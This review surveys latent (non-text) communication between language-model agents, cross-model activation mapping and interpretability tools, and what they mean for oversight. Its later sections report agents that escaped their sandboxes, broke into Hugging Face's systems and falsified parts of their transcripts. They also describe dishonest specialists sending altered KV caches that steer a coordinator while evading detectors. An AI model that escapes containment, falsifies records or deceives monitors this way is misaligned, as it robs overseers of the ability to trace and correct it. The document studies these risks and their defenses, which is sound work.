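Draft-KV's training has three stages. The receiver first learns to reproduce a hidden text from the message alone, then to answer general requests with the help of the sender's draft, and finally to answer science questions. The last stage penalizes the receiver when a mismatched message makes the right answer much less likely than no message would. Interlat's training instead rewards the receiver for reacting differently to a mismatched message. Without the penalty, Draft-KV's pairing gain on ARC-Challenge rose from 45.90 to 47.02 points while its accuracy fell slightly, which shows that harm from mismatched messages can inflate the pairing gain.

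The table shows the results on MMLU-Redux, which none of the training stages used.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft as text | Draft-KV | Mismatched draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.45 | 45.19 | 42.56 | 46.11 | 36.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.45 | 61.47 | 60.19 | 65.07 | 36.84 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.45 | 73.79 | 71.15 | 75.98 | 25.80 |
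| Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.45 | 75.04 | 72.05 | 78.04 | 36.40 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 71.64 | 75.04 | 78.96 | 79.94 | 70.44 |

With the 8B sender, the small receiver more than doubles its score, and a mismatched draft eliminates the gain. Stronger senders also help more. With the 1.7B sender, the pairing gain fell from 28.23 points to 0.09 when the researchers retrained the system to send the keys and values of the question instead of the draft.

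### Did more than an answer get through?

The draft ends with the sender's answer, so a receiver that only copied it would score 75.04% with the 8B sender. That score accounts for 93% of the improvement over the receiver alone, which leaves 3 percentage points to explain.

Wu and colleagues point to questions on which the two models disagree. With the 1.7B sender, the receiver corrected 299 of the sender's 2,170 wrong answers on MMLU-Redux and changed 96 of its 3,462 right answers to wrong ones. But the receiver could have corrected some answers by defaulting to the answer it would have given alone when the sender seemed uncertain. In five of the seven corrections that the researchers describe in detail, the receiver answered correctly on its own. Some of the sender's drafts may also have reached the 512-token limit before stating an answer, and these would be counted as wrong even if the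 sender's internal states favored the right answer.

The message seems to contain more than a letter from A to D. A receiver that simply copied the letter from a mismatched draft would score about 25%, but in most cases the receiver scored almost the same with a mismatched draft as it did alone. The exception is the 4B sender on MMLU-Redux, where the mismatched score was 25.80%. The message may usually include the content of the sender's answer, such as the name of a chemical. The receiver could then look for that content among the options and ignore it if it wasn't there, which would explain the usual pattern.

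Draft-KV beat the same draft sent as text in 33 of 35 tests, by 5.85 points on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the internal states preserve information the words lose. However, they trained the interface on multiple-choice questions and gave the text-based receiver no such training. With the 0.5B receiver, the text version did worse than copying the answer would have, so the small model evidently handled the draft badly. With a 4B receiver, the advantage on MMLU-Redux shrank to 1 point. A fairer comparison would train the text version too. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a text-only baseline on the same data as its latent system.

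Tests in which the researchers split each question's supporting facts at random between the two models give better evidence that the sender can pass on more than an answer. On HotpotQA, the 0.5B receiver alone gave the exact answer 32.28% of the time and the 8B sender alone 35.21%, while Draft-KV reached 42.48%. In one example, the sender was given the fact that a rapper named Khia made the album in the question, and the receiver was given the number of records Khia had sold. Alone, the sender answered "20 million" and the receiver "200,000". With the sender's message, the receiver correctly answered "2 million".

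Such successes weren't typical. Over 14 tests with split facts, the average pairing gain was 13.49 points but the average system gain was 2.51, so most of the pairing gain came from mismatched messages lowering scores. The researchers also sent the sender's draft as text, but they didn't send its facts as text, which would have been the simplest way to give the receiver what it lacked.

Draft-KV is slow, and speed is the main attraction of latent communication. With the 8B sender, it takes 12.02 seconds per question, compared with 0.1 seconds for Cache-to-Cache. The sender spends 11.87 of the 12.02 seconds writing its draft. Before the small receiver gets its message, the sender has written an answer nearly as accurate as the receiver's.

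### Aligned activations that don't help

Draft-KV trains its interface on the receiver's answers. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) instead tests a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, fitted only to reproduce the receiver's activations. After scaling to length 1, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own. The researchers then used the mapped activations while the receiver answered 396 questions that required combining several facts.

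| What the receiver got | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| Text from the sender | 8.3% |
| Mapped activations, added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations, replacing its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Its own activations, put back unchanged | 8.8% |

Adding the mapped activations to the receiver's own made no reliable difference, and replacing the receiver's activations with them ruined its answers. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, which was part of the problem, but correcting their length hardly helped. Mapped activations from the wrong question did about as badly as those from the right one.

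This is another reason not to rely on cosine similarity, but it is weak evidence against latent communication in general. The receiver could hardly do the task, and even text from the sender didn't help it. The receiver also had all the facts in its prompt already, so the sender, which was the smaller model, could add little.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) removed that last problem by hiding the question from the receiver. The study trained a small network to map activations between models, then put one mapped activation into the middle of the receiver at the end of the prompt "Answer:". The receiver wrote up to 25 tokens, and the study tested whether the receiver's own representation of this text was closer to the sender's question than to any of 19 other questions, which would happen 5% of the time by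 chance.

| Sender and receiver | Mapped activation matches the right question | Generated text, right activation | Generated text, mismatched activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral 7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

A fourth map, from Qwen2 to the encoder of FLAN-T5, did no better than chance at matching questions, so the study didn't use it for generation. The other three maps were about equally good at matching, but only one changed the receiver's text in the intended direction. It succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts (10 questions, each repeated three times), which is barely statistically significant.

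The receiver picked up something closer to the topic of the sender's question than the question itself. When the sender's question was about the square of 9, the receiver wrote about the area of a triangle. When it was about the number of wheels on a bicycle, the receiver wrote about the number of legs on animals. A single activation at one position may be too small a part of what the receiver needs, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues found when they deleted parts of a cache.

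### Messages between diffusion models

The models described so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a masked answer and revises it over several passes, so two such models can exchange messages before either answer is finished. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) compress the sender's state into four vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the message is one kilobyte, less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-8B's cache for a single token. They keep the language models frozen and train only the layers that write and read the messages.

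The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts divided between the agents. In the second, one agent knows which of ten entries to look up and the other has the table, so the first must send a request and the second a reply. The third uses QASC, a set of science questions with eight answer options each, and gives each agent one of the two facts needed.

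| Task | No message | Right messages | Mismatched messages | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | – |
| Request and reply | 9.8% | 100% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

The first two tasks show that the receiver uses the content it receives. Changing one of the sender's facts made the receiver switch to the answer implied by the new fact 72.9% of the time in the chain task and every time in the request task.

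On the science questions, the pairing gain of 34.0 points consists of 8.2 points of system gain and 25.8 points of harm. The receiver evidently relies too much on its messages, which Draft-KV's penalty would discourage.

Timing also mattered. A single late message can't work for the request task, because the second agent needs the request before it can look anything up. On the science questions, where each agent can study its own fact first, one late message was 7 points better than four exchanges. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages interrupt each agent's work on its own evidence.

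The science result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers trained the messages to preserve the answer label, so a late message could consist mostly of the sender's best guess, made after it had finished working. The receiver would then be combining that guess with its own, rather than combining facts. Each task also needed its own trained layers, and the study didn't compare the messages with text, which could have conveyed the requested entry in a word or two.

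### When latent messages carry usable content

In these experiments, the content of a latent message improves the receiver's answers only when the sender has something the receiver lacks and the receiver can read the message. What the receiver lacks may be a fact, as in the audit, or a worked-out answer, as in Draft-KV. It may be able to read the message because it is a copy of the sender or because it was trained to. On standard benchmarks, the receiver in LatentMAS can read the message but lacks nothing the sender has, since both agents have the same question and the same abilities. When the audit gave the sender private facts, the receiver in Cache-to-Cache could not read the message.

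Neither condition makes a latent message better than text. In the audit, the receiver scored 98.7–100% when given the facts as text and 85.1–100% when given the right cache. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, set out to show that internal states can convey complex concepts that words can't. At first the measurements looked promising. Converting a message to text and back lost 88% of the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the original activations. A probe identified the concept with 99.4% accuracy from the features and 80.4% from the text.

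On actual tasks, though, the latent channel matched text but never beat it, and adding the features to a text message didn't help. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly describe the wording, not the meaning that the tasks required. The tasks were about recognizing concepts across languages, so the result might not hold for harder problems. But it suggests that the thousands of extra bits in an activation are a poor reason to send it. A better reason is to save time when the sender has already processed something long that the receiver hasn't seen, and writing out what matters would be slow.

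## Do these methods make AI systems easier or harder to oversee?

Mapping activations between models can make oversight easier because inspectors can then use a tool built for one model on another, but the benefit is limited because maps tend to lose whatever is unique to the new model. Latent communication, in which agents exchange internal states instead of text, makes oversight harder because it replaces messages that people and monitoring software could have read. This harm is still mostly a future risk, as there appears to be no public evidence that any deployed product uses latent communication between its agents.

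### Reading a large model with a small model's explainer

Whenever a developer releases a new model, inspectors need either new probes and SAEs or a map that transfers the old ones. Transferred probes keep most of their accuracy if the texts used to fit the map cover the concept, but each probe detects only a concept that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool, which describes an activation in ordinary language.

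A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under inspection. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation as input in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the original activations.

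Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

Training such an explainer is expensive, so Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested whether one trained on Qwen3-1.7B could also read the 8B and 30B models of the same family. The procedure has four steps:

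1. Run the same texts through both models and fit two ridge maps, one in each direction, between layers about 70% of the way through.
2. Map an activation from the larger model into the small model's space.
3. Have the small model's verbalizer describe it.
4. Have the reconstructor turn the description back into an activation, and map that into the larger model's space.

The table shows how much of the variance survived on web and chat text.

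| Model under inspection | Maps alone | Maps and explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (no map needed) | – | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.584 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.686 | 0.386 |

Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the text step, but the maps alone lose 42% of the variance in the 8B model and 31% in the 30B model, at least as much as the text step then removes. The explainer also kept only 0.304 of the variance on the small model's own reasoning. That is a serious weakness, because inspectors often want to read a model's reasoning most.

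A second test checked whether the descriptions reflected the larger model or only the text. Vitenko took about 964 paragraph breaks in written reasoning where the small and large models differed in how likely they were to express doubt about their work next. If the descriptions reflected the larger model, they should mention doubt more often where that model was more likely to express it. They did, but only slightly, with a rank correlation between 0.07 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

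This weakness probably comes from the use of regression. The map into the small model's space learns to predict what the small model would compute for the same text, so it ignores anything in the larger model's activation that doesn't help with that prediction. The explainer therefore receives something close to what the small model would compute. If an inspector were looking for an ability or a plan that only the larger model has, the map would discard the information they needed. Carried probes have the same limitation.

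Steering transferred more easily. Vitenko took 35 places in one solution where the small model was about to express doubt about its work, edited the descriptions to predict that it would continue instead, and averaged the changes into one steering vector. When mapped into larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, the vector shortened answers to 400 maths questions by 30–35%, while random vectors sent through the same maps lengthened them. But the vector also suppresses some useful self-checking, and it lowered the larger models' accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 6 points.

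### Features that fail to transfer

If a map loses what is unique to a model, a failed transfer may be informative. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses this idea to compare a new model with a familiar one without inspecting everything in both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken start with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It has one dictionary of features, and each feature has a direction in both models. Training favors features that help rebuild both models' activations, so it tends to miss those that matter in only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve a small part of the dictionary for each model, and the features in that part can rebuild only that model's activations.

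They then check each candidate without using the dictionary. They fit a linear map between the models, use it to map the feature's direction from one model to the other, and steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the mapped one. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. An exclusivity score of 5 means the two models responded quite differently.

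Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening its feature made it produce propaganda, while weakening the feature made it give a more truthful answer. The researchers were looking for political features, but in a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. All of these features had the maximum score of 5.

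Most of the features the method flagged as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it only as a first screen. The results also vary between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four out of five.

Calling the feature "exclusive" means only that no linear map matched it to a direction in Llama. Llama has presumably still learned what alignment with the Communist Party is, and the failure may be due to the map. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted their map on maths problems, the transferred refusal direction had almost no effect, although both models could refuse. A score of 5 could likewise mean that the fitting texts contained too little about Chinese politics. Refitting the map with relevant texts and checking whether the feature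 still failed to transfer would help to separate these explanations.

### What investigators lose without a transcript

Liu notes that when agents communicate in text, their conversation also serves as an audit log. Investigators relied on such records after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from the message board the agents used to talk to one another. They couldn't query the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report never mentions activations.

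OpenAI has said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the agents had exchanged caches instead of posting messages, there would have been no message board to read. They might still have written out their reasoning, but in a system like LatentMAS, where only the last agent produces words, most of that would be missing too.

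Text isn't fully reliable evidence either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Agents' language can also drift. Hospodářské noviny's *Poplatek za zdržné plus ústní paměť* describes a study in which agents built on several companies' models began to invent their own expressions within days. One wrote that a paper "ate three cold hands", meaning three independent reviewers had checked it.

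Models are also writing down less of what they compute. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. It also cites a similar finding by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

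So latent communication would remove a source of evidence that is already getting worse, but the loss would still be large. A person can work out what "three cold hands" means from how the agents used the phrase elsewhere, as the researchers did, but can't interpret a KV cache without special tools.

Liu suggests a compromise in which agents use text wherever people need to oversee them, such as in final answers and justifications, and latent messages for intermediate exchanges. This would keep the answers readable, but the evidence in the July incident came from the intermediate exchanges. A stricter version would require a short text summary with every latent message. That helps only if the summary matches the vectors, and nothing in the design ensures that it does.

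### Turning vectors back into text

Another option is to let agents exchange vectors and translate the vectors for human readers. This is fairly simple with CIPHER, because one can look up the word nearest to each vector. Translating activations requires something like a natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions are only partly faithful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often include false details but usually get the theme right. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. Vitenko gives a similar case, in which the description was right that the small model had just found a contradiction in its geometry, but quoted a sentence that appears nowhere in the solution. Training allows these errors because it rewards descriptions that lead to the right activation, whether or not they are true.

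Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm what they find with other methods.

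That is good enough to flag a suspicious message for closer study, but not to establish which file, amount or person one agent told another about. Similarly, Mistral could recover the topic of xRAG's soft tokens but few of the names and numbers.

Messages between agents would be harder to translate than the activations in these tests. The autoencoder reads one layer at one token, in a model it was trained on, while a cache contains keys and values for every layer and often for hundreds of tokens. The wordless steps in LatentMAS may also differ from the ordinary text the explainer was trained on. Because the explainer writes several paragraphs about a single activation, translating every message as it passes would take far more time than latent communication saves. A system could translate a sample of messages, or store them all for investigators to translate later, but caches take up a lot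 of space.

Lindsey reports that translating a network's internal activity into text has proved more workable than fully explaining its mechanisms, and that some of Anthropic's production monitors build on this approach. But the team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### False and altered caches

A readable summary sent with a latent message can also create false confidence. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a system in which several specialists each hold part of the evidence. Each sends a coordinator a short text statement and its full KV cache, and a verifier checks the statements.

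When all the specialists were honest, the coordinator gave the exact answer to 33.8% of 65 questions with caches and 23.1% with text alone, a difference of seven questions, in tests with Qwen3-4B. The caches took up about 279 MB per question. Brito and Baquero examined 21 correct answers and found that removing an essential specialist changed 10 of them, so the coordinator was using at least some of what the specialists sent.

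The verifier offered little protection against a dishonest specialist, because it examined the statements but the coordinator acted on the caches. A specialist could send a reasonable statement with a cache that didn't match it. Some false caches steered the coordinator towards a chosen wrong answer, and badly corrupted ones reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

Brito and Baquero first tried to detect bad caches from their numerical values. A filter that rejected unusually large values stopped the crudest changes. It caught none of the changes designed to evade it, and the share of exact answers fell from 32.3% to 7.7%. A trained detector did no better than discarding caches at random. Detection is difficult partly because an honest specialist's cache can look unusual when that specialist received evidence that no other specialist did.

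An ordinary cryptographic check worked, accepting all 774 honest caches and rejecting all 295 altered ones. The sender computes a code from a secret key, its own identity, the text statement and a digital fingerprint of the cache. The receiver recomputes the code on arrival, and the two codes differ if the cache has changed. Cryptography of this kind detects almost any change by design, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the implementation works.

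*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a faint pattern, detectable only with a secret key, in the cache itself. In a chain of four agents, the pattern was verified correctly in all 1,500 handoffs, with no false alarms. Accuracy on school maths was essentially unchanged, at 92.4% with the pattern and 92.0% without it. If someone altered only some layers, the check showed which ones. The pattern also survives in later agents' caches, so an operator can still look for it three handoffs downstream, which a code attached to a single message doesn't allow.

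Neither check can detect a dishonest sender. In Brito and Baquero's system, a compromised specialist can produce a false cache and sign it correctly. In Beheshti and Xu's, each agent holds its own key, and they acknowledge that a compromised agent could mark false content itself, although they present their pattern as a solution to this problem. Checking earlier agents' patterns later in the chain catches only some of this false content.

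A person or another model can compare the claims in a text message with the evidence, but they can't do this with a cache until someone can translate it accurately. Agents can lie in text as well, and a signature on a text message doesn't make it true.

### Do deployed products use latent communication?

Production systems share KV caches among agents to avoid processing the same text twice. NVIDIA describes coding tools such as Claude Code, in which every request repeats the whole conversation so far, most of which is already in the cache. In a team of four Claude Opus agents, 97.2% of cache lookups succeeded, and the system read nearly 12 tokens from the cache for every one it wrote. The agents still communicate in text, so there is still a transcript of what they said. Liu separates this kind of reuse from latent messages for the same reason.

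Latent messages still seem to be used only in research systems and competition entries. A Russian news report, *Российские математики научили нейросети общаться без слов* (2026), describes a startup, Mostik, that connected GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, to a Qwen model with 4 billion. The hybrid performed about halfway between the two and cost a twentieth as much to run as the large model. A system built this way reached the top of the ranking on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark, but the company is withholding the details until the contest is over. The report mentions no product.

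The technical obstacles are getting smaller. *Swarm Telepathy* (Gutfreund, 2026) presents a method for transferring caches between models from different families, to a receiver that has not processed the text. Both models stay frozen, and training the translator takes less than one day on a single GPU. In tests with 12 models from six families, it was on average four times faster than text messages and 40% more accurate. As with earlier systems, the accuracy gain may depend heavily on how well the text-based agents were set up.

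Outsiders might not notice if a company adopted such a method, because most commercial providers hide their models' internal states. TechRadar's *New AI-to-AI technique replaces human 'bottleneck' with an AI 'modem'* points out that nobody outside these companies knows for certain whether any already uses something similar.
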